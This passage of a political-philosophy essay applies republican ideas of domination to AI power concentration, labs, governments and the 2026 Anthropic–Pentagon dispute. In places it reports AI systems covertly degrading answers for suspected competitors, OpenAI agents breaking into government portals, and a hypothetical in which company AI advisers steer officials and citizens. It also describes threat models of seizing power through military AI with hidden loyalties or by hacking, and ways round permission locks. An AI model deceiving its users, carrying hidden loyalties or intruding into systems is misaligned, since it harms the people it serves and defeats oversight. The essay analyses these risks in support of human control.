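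Small groups of masters are a harder case for republicans, because three masters who know each other could easily find that they want the same thing. Lovett and Pettit grant that the slave may have good reason to fear and flatter them, but they attribute this to the probability that the masters will acquire a joint power they may not yet have. A defender of negative liberty would say much the same. If probability is enough to explain why this slave should be careful, it could also explain why the slave of a single kindly master should be. Pettit answers that the slave of the single master has a further complaint, about a power that already exists. But the two slaves might behave identically and differ only in how the theory classifies them.

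Simpson is also partly right about virtue. The two neighbours are stopped by the people they might approach, who would refuse or report them. Each would-be attacker therefore faces an outside obstacle, as republicans require, but the neighbourhood as a whole is restrained only by the decency of its residents. This protection is still better than a kind master's because it survives a few people turning bad, though it fails when most turn bad together, as in Pettit's café full of racists. Lovett and Pettit reply that governments can make such cooperation harder, and they quote Simpson's remark that it is "a triumph of governance" when mob violence becomes unlikely.

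Lovett and Pettit acknowledge that popular control can fail. Citizens may not expect support if the government intimidates anyone who protests, or if people have grown too comfortable to care. So their reply shows only that the people can check the state under the right conditions, and AI could change those conditions.

### Soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers

Simpson observes in a footnote that Pettit's account does not strictly require elections. If a government could learn what everyone wanted by other means, perhaps one day from their web searches and posts, and gave each person equal weight, the people would still control it as long as they were ready to resist if it stopped doing so. A generous laboratory with a decisive lead could probably learn what people want better than elections do. Whether people controlled the laboratory would then depend only on whether they could resist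 it.

Lovett and Pettit ask whether citizens know what their fellow citizens think and have a strategy. They assume the strategy would hurt the government if carried out. In the past it usually would have, because rulers needed soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, and any of them could refuse.

Soldiers and officials could become dispensable first. Suppose that each helper in a plot to seize power has a one-in-a-hundred chance of exposing it. With a thousand helpers, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. With a hundred it is about 37 per cent, and with ten about 90 per cent. The figures are invented, and real helpers influence one another, but they illustrate how the danger can rise steeply before machines replace everybody. Forethought warns of the extreme case, an AI workforce loyal to one leader, with hardly any human helpers left. 80,000 Hours describes three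 ways in which someone could gain control of enough military AI to take over a country. The systems might be trained to obey an official instead of the law, their makers might give them hidden loyalties, or an attacker might hack them. It adds that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power, if they could persuade the rest of the army not to intervene.

The loss of workers' and taxpayers' power to refuse would be slower and have wider effects. Carvalho argues that the owners of capital have always depended on other people's skill and labour, and that sufficiently capable AI and robots would change this. He thinks western governments built welfare states, public schools and public health care largely because they feared socialist revolution. In his view, elites who needed nobody would have reason to dismantle these, and no self-interested reason to support a basic income. 80,000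 Hours argues that governments now benefit from having healthy and productive citizens because such citizens pay more tax. If AI companies provided most of the revenue, that incentive would disappear even if elections continued.

The generous laboratory would therefore be a purer case of a kindly master than a factory owner who pays good wages. A kind owner still has to reckon with a strike, but nobody could put pressure on the laboratory by withholding something it needed. Carvalho even expects AI companies to gain the kind of power strikers have, since a company could do to a country what a general strike does by cutting off systems the country had come to rely on.

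AI could also weaken the two conditions that Lovett and Pettit do discuss. 80,000 Hours worries that secrecy, rapid change, mass persuasion and biased AI advisers would leave people unable to understand what was happening or to coordinate against it. In its fictional example, a company's systems supply a government council with its forecasts, proposals and security checks. When the president proposes blocking the company's merger, the systems predict economic collapse and his proposal fails. The company's executives could seize the council outright but never need to. Citizens are neither frightened nor apathetic, but their own AI advisers tell them that all is well, so they have no reason to think that anyone else would join a protest.

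### How much of this is evidence

Most of this is argument. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk and deliberately traces a worst case. 80,000 Hours considers the economic routes to concentrated power quite speculative, and says that interference with people's understanding is the least studied part of the problem.

There is better historical evidence that rulers make concessions when they need their subjects' cooperation than that they withdraw those concessions when they no longer need it. Fear of revolution may have produced the welfare state, but voters, courts and habit might keep it in place after that need ended. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. This could be because a plotter would need too many willing people, or because officials there would not think of joining a coup, and only the second protection has a chance of surviving automation.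 No country has yet done without taxpayers, soldiers and officials all at once. Some oil-rich states need few taxpayers, but they still need soldiers and officials, so at best they test what happens when people can't check a ruler by refusing to pay taxes.

There are also reasons to expect less change. AI may turn out less powerful than these writers fear. 80,000 Hours cites an older survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but gave the same chance of it automating every occupation only by 2116. Someone planning a coup might not trust an AI army that could turn on him. People who hold power now, including voters, would fight to keep it if they could see what was happening, and better AI tools might help them see it. Carvalho also allows that AI might bring unprecedented freedom. The case for worry is strongest for soldiers and officials,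 since a plotter needs to replace only some of them, and weaker for the working population as a whole.

### Ceasing to serve

Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French magistrate, thought that subjects always had the power to end a tyranny. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, he pointed out that a tyrant is one man who depends on his subjects to watch and act for him. He argued that they could bring him down without attacking him, by refusing to serve.

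Subjects sustain a despot by paying taxes and obeying laws, but Pettit thinks it is a fallacy to conclude that they could all stop. Each complies expecting the rest to do the same. They have no plan that would let each expect the others to stop too, and anyone who stops alone goes to prison.

Pettit is right that dependence alone gives subjects no power. But people under a despot can sometimes form the shared plan they lack. In Leipzig in 1989, opponents of the East German government gathered after the Monday prayers at a city-centre church, which gave them a time and place everybody knew. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched, and the armed police and soldiers the government had brought in did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The protesters succeeded because they could act together and because the government depended on men who could decide not to fire.

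La Boétie saw that rulers need their subjects to serve them, and he assumed that subjects could all stop together. Pettit explains why they often can't. A controller with enough AI would not need people to keep watch or carry out its orders, so even perfectly organised subjects could not bring it down by ceasing to serve. Better tools for coordinating protest would not help them, because the controller would no longer depend on anything they could withhold.

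### Before the lead is decisive

A laboratory's lead over the people it affects is decisive only if they cannot stop it from doing what it chooses, and people who cannot stop it do not control it. So no one's power over a group of people can be both decisive and controlled by that group at the same time.

They can, however, describe an arrangement that divides control among several parties. Simpson mentions a nuclear weapon that three officials can launch only by turning their keys at the same moment, so they have the power only together. Suppose a country's most capable AI would run only while the legislature, a court and the company that built it each renewed its permission every month. Even if the country had a decisive lead over the rest of the world, any of the three could halt the system, and none could direct it alone. Each would have what Lovett and Pettit hope to find in a democratic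 people, an ability to stop abuse that is not also an ability to attack someone. Letting the public give the system orders would be different, because the reply to Simpson depends on the people having only a few shared plans, and an AI that could make new ones for them would remove that limit.

The holders of such keys might collude, or engineers might find a way round the keys. If everyone's income came through the system, the court might not dare to switch it off, which would weaken the check. The keys could also recreate the guardian problem on a smaller scale, since 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves.

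A controller with decisive power might later choose to install the keys, and its power would then be controlled and no longer decisive. But nobody could make it do so, and until it did, people would depend on its kindness. Anyone who wants control as a right has to secure it before the lead becomes decisive, and in a form that automation does not weaken. A strong trade union or an army of conscripts might restrain a laboratory or a government today but no longer do so in ten years, even if nobody had broken a rule. Control over the machines themselves would be more likely to last.

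Simpson considers whether something without a will could protect people, since a protector with a will needs watching. He concludes that social norms can't, because they ultimately rely on people to enforce them, but that machines perhaps could one day. A lock that prevented an AI system from running without the proper permissions would be a modest example. The people who designed and maintained the lock would still need watching, but others could inspect it before relying on it, which nobody can do with a guard's future intentions.

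Outsiders may find it hard to tell how much time they have, since a laboratory would normally learn what its newest system can do before anyone else. Unless outsiders can inspect unreleased systems, their last chance to insist on control might pass before they know it has come.

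## Several controllers, and people in other countries

If people can insist on control only before a lead becomes decisive, it may be simpler to prevent anyone from gaining one. Several laboratories or countries could each hold powerful AI without any of them being able to do as it liked with the rest of the world. This might leave people with no master or with several.

### No monopoly on intelligence

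Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues for spreading power in *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory. He begins with Amodei's suggestion that AI systems might one day hand out resources to people according to what the systems thought worth rewarding. Barak thinks the AI would then treat people as a parent treats children, which is close to being a benevolent dictator. He concludes that no party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. He doesn't think a model's personality, however good, can replace the democratic process. He wrote the essay after a discussion with OpenAI's Sam Altman, but says the views are his own.

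Barak recalls the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s, who hoped that small, cheap computers would free people from the large machines of companies such as IBM. The personal computer grew out of their movement, but AI systems are moving into ever larger data centres, and Barak accepts that AI improves with more computing power. He thinks people and legislators can still decide who controls these systems, though he says little about how.

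Barak argues against concentrating AI for the sake of safety, saying that governments have often used threats, including real ones, to take away people's freedoms. There were many Soviet spies in Senator McCarthy's time, and the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed was partly aimed at real terrorists, but Barak thinks people lost too much liberty in both cases. These examples are good evidence that governments overreact, but weaker evidence about Herd's case, in which a single owner of a powerful system could kill almost everybody. Barak's other point is harder for Herd to answer. Violent revolutions often end in authoritarian rule, and Barak doubts that a centralised project would lead to a decentralised future either.

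Rivals may also keep one another decent. Most people behave well partly because they depend on others of roughly equal strength, who can criticise them or refuse to work with them. Herd expects security to improve a ruler's character, but on this view a ruler secure enough to need nobody would lose one of his reasons to behave well.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the technology entrepreneur Andy Konwinski objects that a handful of companies already decide who may work on the most advanced AI. He proposes a publicly and privately funded research commons, where scientists could use the best models without joining one of those companies. He admits that the commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets. It could find faults in their systems, but it could not stop a laboratory that ignored its findings.

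### Three laboratories

Suppose no government can overrule three equally strong laboratories, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Mary runs her shop on Alder's systems. While the three compete, she can move to Birch if Alder treats her badly. If moving costs her £50, Alder can make her put up with about £50 worth of bad treatment before she leaves, and with far more if moving would mean rebuilding her whole business. Competition can therefore give her some of the protection that law would, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that well-ordered markets might reduce domination.

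Mary also has to know that Alder is treating her badly. Konwinski describes a policy that let Anthropic silently worsen its product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticised it, but until then an affected user might just have thought the model was poor. Mary can also overestimate her choices by counting sellers. If a hundred companies all sell access to Alder's model, switching between them won't get her away from Alder.

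Competition does much less to protect people who have nothing to spend. If Mary lives on an allowance from Alder, Birch has no commercial reason to take over the payments, so she could leave Alder only by giving up her income.

Even a paying customer who has left Alder may still be in its power, because Alder could break into her new systems or empty her bank account. Her safety would then depend on whether Birch and Cedar could stop it. Suppose each laboratory independently has a 1 per cent chance each year of deciding to abuse its power.

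| Arrangement | Chance of abuse in a year | Who could abuse people at will? |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 1 per cent | That laboratory |
| Three that cannot stop one another | About 3 per cent | Each of them |
| Three, any two of which can and will stop the other | About 0.03 per cent | None of them alone |
| Three that make all their decisions together | 1 per cent, if they are as reliable as one laboratory | The three as one body |

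Dividing control of AI among several laboratories can make people safer or less safe, depending on whether the laboratories can stop one another. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of abusing its power in any year. Three laboratories that cannot stop one another are about three times as dangerous as one, and they give people three masters. If any two can stop the third, abuse succeeds only when at least two turn bad in the same year, which makes people more than thirty times safer than they would be under one laboratory. Most of that gain depends on the laboratories' risks being independent. If a tenth of each laboratory's risk came from something that affected all three at once, such as a flaw in a shared training method, the yearly chance of abuse would rise from 0.03 to about 0.12 per cent.

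The third arrangement also assumes that Birch and Cedar would step in. They probably would if Alder's abuse threatened to make it stronger than them, but they would have less reason to if Alder mistreated a few thousand people who made no difference to the balance of power. Rivals may even keep the balance at other people's expense. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took some of Poland's territory, partly so that none of them would gain more than the others, and by 1795 they had divided up the whole country.

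A republican would therefore want Mary to have a right, enforceable in court, to help from Birch and Cedar. If she can only hope that their interests match hers, she is safer than she would be under one laboratory, but she still depends on what they want.

Suppose the three companies begin to collude. They can meet Lovett and Pettit's conditions for a joint power much more easily than a town full of strangers can, since their managers can ask one another what they want and agree on a plan. They may already meet for good reasons, such as warning one another about customers who are trying to build biological weapons. Say they set up a shared list of people whom none of them will serve. The following year Alder adds Mary to the list because she has criticised the company. The three still compete on price, but none of them will serve her.

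On Pettit's account, the list gives the laboratories a dominating power before anybody misuses it, because they can already shut out whomever they like. A republican could accept the list if the laboratories let an outside body decide who goes on it, told those people why, and gave them somewhere to appeal. Regulators would then have to examine what the laboratories do together as carefully as what each does alone.

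The three would also stop being separate, without any agreement among them, if one government could give orders to all of them.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic could do to each other

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon each learned how much the other could harm it. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted its AI contracts to allow any lawful use. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for weapons that select and attack targets without any human involvement.

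Anthropic's power came from being hard to replace. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Claude was then the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) said that disentangling the military from Anthropic would be very painful, and that the company would "pay a price" for it. Anthropic could also influence the military's work through the way it trained Claude. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's account of the later litigation, gives two examples from the government's evidence. Claude had refused to answer questions from an agency's researchers, and Anthropic had warned that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Amodei had denied ever objecting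 to particular military operations.

The government could do much more to Anthropic. Amodei reported threats to remove the company from the Pentagon's systems, label it a supply-chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop its safeguards. He pointed out that the last two contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business.

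The Pentagon had another supplier, and announced a deal with OpenAI on the same day as the first of these measures. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the military could switch. A laboratory's refusal can restrain a government only if the other laboratories would refuse too. Spreading AI among many companies therefore frees a government from any one company's objections, just as it frees Mary from Alder's. Whether that is welcome or dangerous depends on whether voters control the government.

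Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August the California court found the designation unlawful, and the judge called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns risks from an "adversary", whereas the second covers "any person" who might manipulate the software. The appeals court also held that no harm had come from the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure before the designation. The California court's order still blocks the broader designation, but the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its own contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's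 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The government's supporters had a good argument, close to the republican one. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the American people, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Pettit likewise thinks that a master's good intentions don't reduce his power. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's managers, and Amodei agreed that no private company should make operational decisions.

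But the same reasoning applies to the government. Breaking Defense quoted Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department had "no interest" in using AI for either disputed purpose. That was an assurance about intentions, which the Pentagon wouldn't accept from its supplier. Requiring every use to be lawful would not have settled the matter. Amodei noted that the government can already legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's whole life.

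Anthropic's refusal protected Americans from this surveillance, but only as long as the company kept refusing, and only from surveillance that used its own model. An act of Congress would have protected them from both the company and the department. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes an earlier order in which the appeals court weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. That comparison did not include the people whom the surveillance would cover.

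### The last penny

Anthropic's refusal covered only surveillance inside the United States. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so the rule he defended did not protect people in other countries.

A US government order on 12 June 2026 showed how exposed people in other countries were. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order told the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter gave no details of the danger, though Anthropic understood that the government believed someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The company couldn't reliably check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't target.

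According to Financial Express's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*, the Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June. It had already let more than a hundred trusted companies and institutions use Mythos again. Anthropic had widened early access for Indian companies and developers only days before the order.

Other models remained available, so the order had little effect on anyone's basic liberties, and the government may have had good reason for it. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as it uses a transparent process set by statute. But an Indian developer could not vote for the officials who gave the order or make them explain it. She regained access to the models because the US government and Anthropic resolved their dispute.

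Republicans have long discussed people in her position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a colony whose people have no political rights, but whose imperial rulers mostly leave them alone. The colony then wins independence, and its new government passes more laws and interferes with its people more than the empire did. If freedom means non-interference, independence made them less free. Republicans say they became freer, because the empire could have interfered with them as much as it liked.

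A nation that governs itself can still be a master abroad, as the scientist and dissenting minister Joseph Priestley argued about the American colonies in 1769. He did not describe the people of England as tyrants, but he argued that if they could make the colonists pay one penny, by the same power "they may compel them to pay the last penny they have".

Priestley's argument also explains why being able to leave matters. A shop can charge Mary a penny too much but can't take her last penny, because she would go elsewhere first. The colonists couldn't leave without a war. A country that depends on a state with decisive AI power couldn't win its independence even by fighting, since by definition nobody could stop that state.

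Someone who cares only about probability would answer that a decent democracy is very unlikely to take the last penny. That may be true of the present voters. But people abroad cannot vote to protect themselves if those voters change their minds, and a candidate might win votes at home by promising to make foreigners pay.

Republicans apply the idea to peoples as well as individuals, since Pettit's definition, as the Encyclopedia gives it, covers groups. To stop dominating people abroad, a state with decisive AI power would have to give foreigners some of the control that its citizens have. It could begin by publishing general rules about who may use its systems, giving reasons when it cuts people off, and letting them appeal to a body that it did not appoint. With these measures, the Indian developer could have challenged the June order, though she would still have had no part in making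 the rules.

Other countries could share control more fully if the system ran only while they kept renewing their permission, as a legislature, a court and a company might each do within one country. Giving every country a veto would probably fail. If each of 190 countries had a 1 per cent chance of refusing in any month, all of them would agree in only about 15 per cent of months. With five regional bodies the figure would be about 95 per cent, though the largest country in each region might then decide for its neighbours. A dictator's veto would also protect him rather than the people he rules, so republicans who want peoples to control the system together also need each people to control its own government.

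Many governments would rather have their own AI. Segal reports that the European Union, India, Japan and others hope to depend less on Washington and Beijing by gaining an advantage in some part of the industry, such as chips or energy. As of May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in AI clusters, and China about 15 per cent. Segal thinks that countries behind them would never catch up if AI systems learned to improve themselves quickly. He also warns that companies could cut a weaker state off from their models in a dispute over tax or content moderation. That state would then have two possible masters, a foreign government and a foreign company, neither of them elected by its citizens.

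### Talks between two powers

As long as the United States and China are rivals, countries that depend on one of them can threaten to turn to the other. The two governments have also begun to talk about AI. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

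On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to have a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. It also reported that the presidents would meet again in mid-December.

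These measures could make an accidental war or a runaway system less likely, which would benefit everyone, including people with no say in the talks. The agreement about military decisions also has some value to a republican, because a human being in the chain of command might refuse an order, as soldiers did in Leipzig. But Bessent spoke only of "a human being", and one loyal commander would meet that condition. Keeping AI under human control also doesn't settle which humans control it, and a kindly master could be one of them.

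Neither government has offered other countries a share in its decisions. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, in the Brazilian news magazine *Veja*, reported that Xi, in Shenzhen, called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's dangers, while Trump said the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of AI. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The owners of those data centres would have to follow a rule made in Washington.

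So the two powers do not seem to be colluding as laboratories might, at least for now. If they agreed to run the most advanced AI together, smaller countries could no longer turn from one to the other. But intense rivalry is also dangerous, because each side may cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Other countries can therefore want the two to cooperate on accidents but remain rivals over everything else, though they have little influence over whether the cooperation goes further.

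The warning channel would be an easy place to include other countries. Veja mentions that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government portal as well as American government websites. Under the plan Bessent described, Washington and Beijing would warn each other of serious incidents, with no provision for warning a country like Australia. The two governments had not settled the details as of 19 November, so they could still add other countries. Those countries would receive warnings but gain no new power to act on them.
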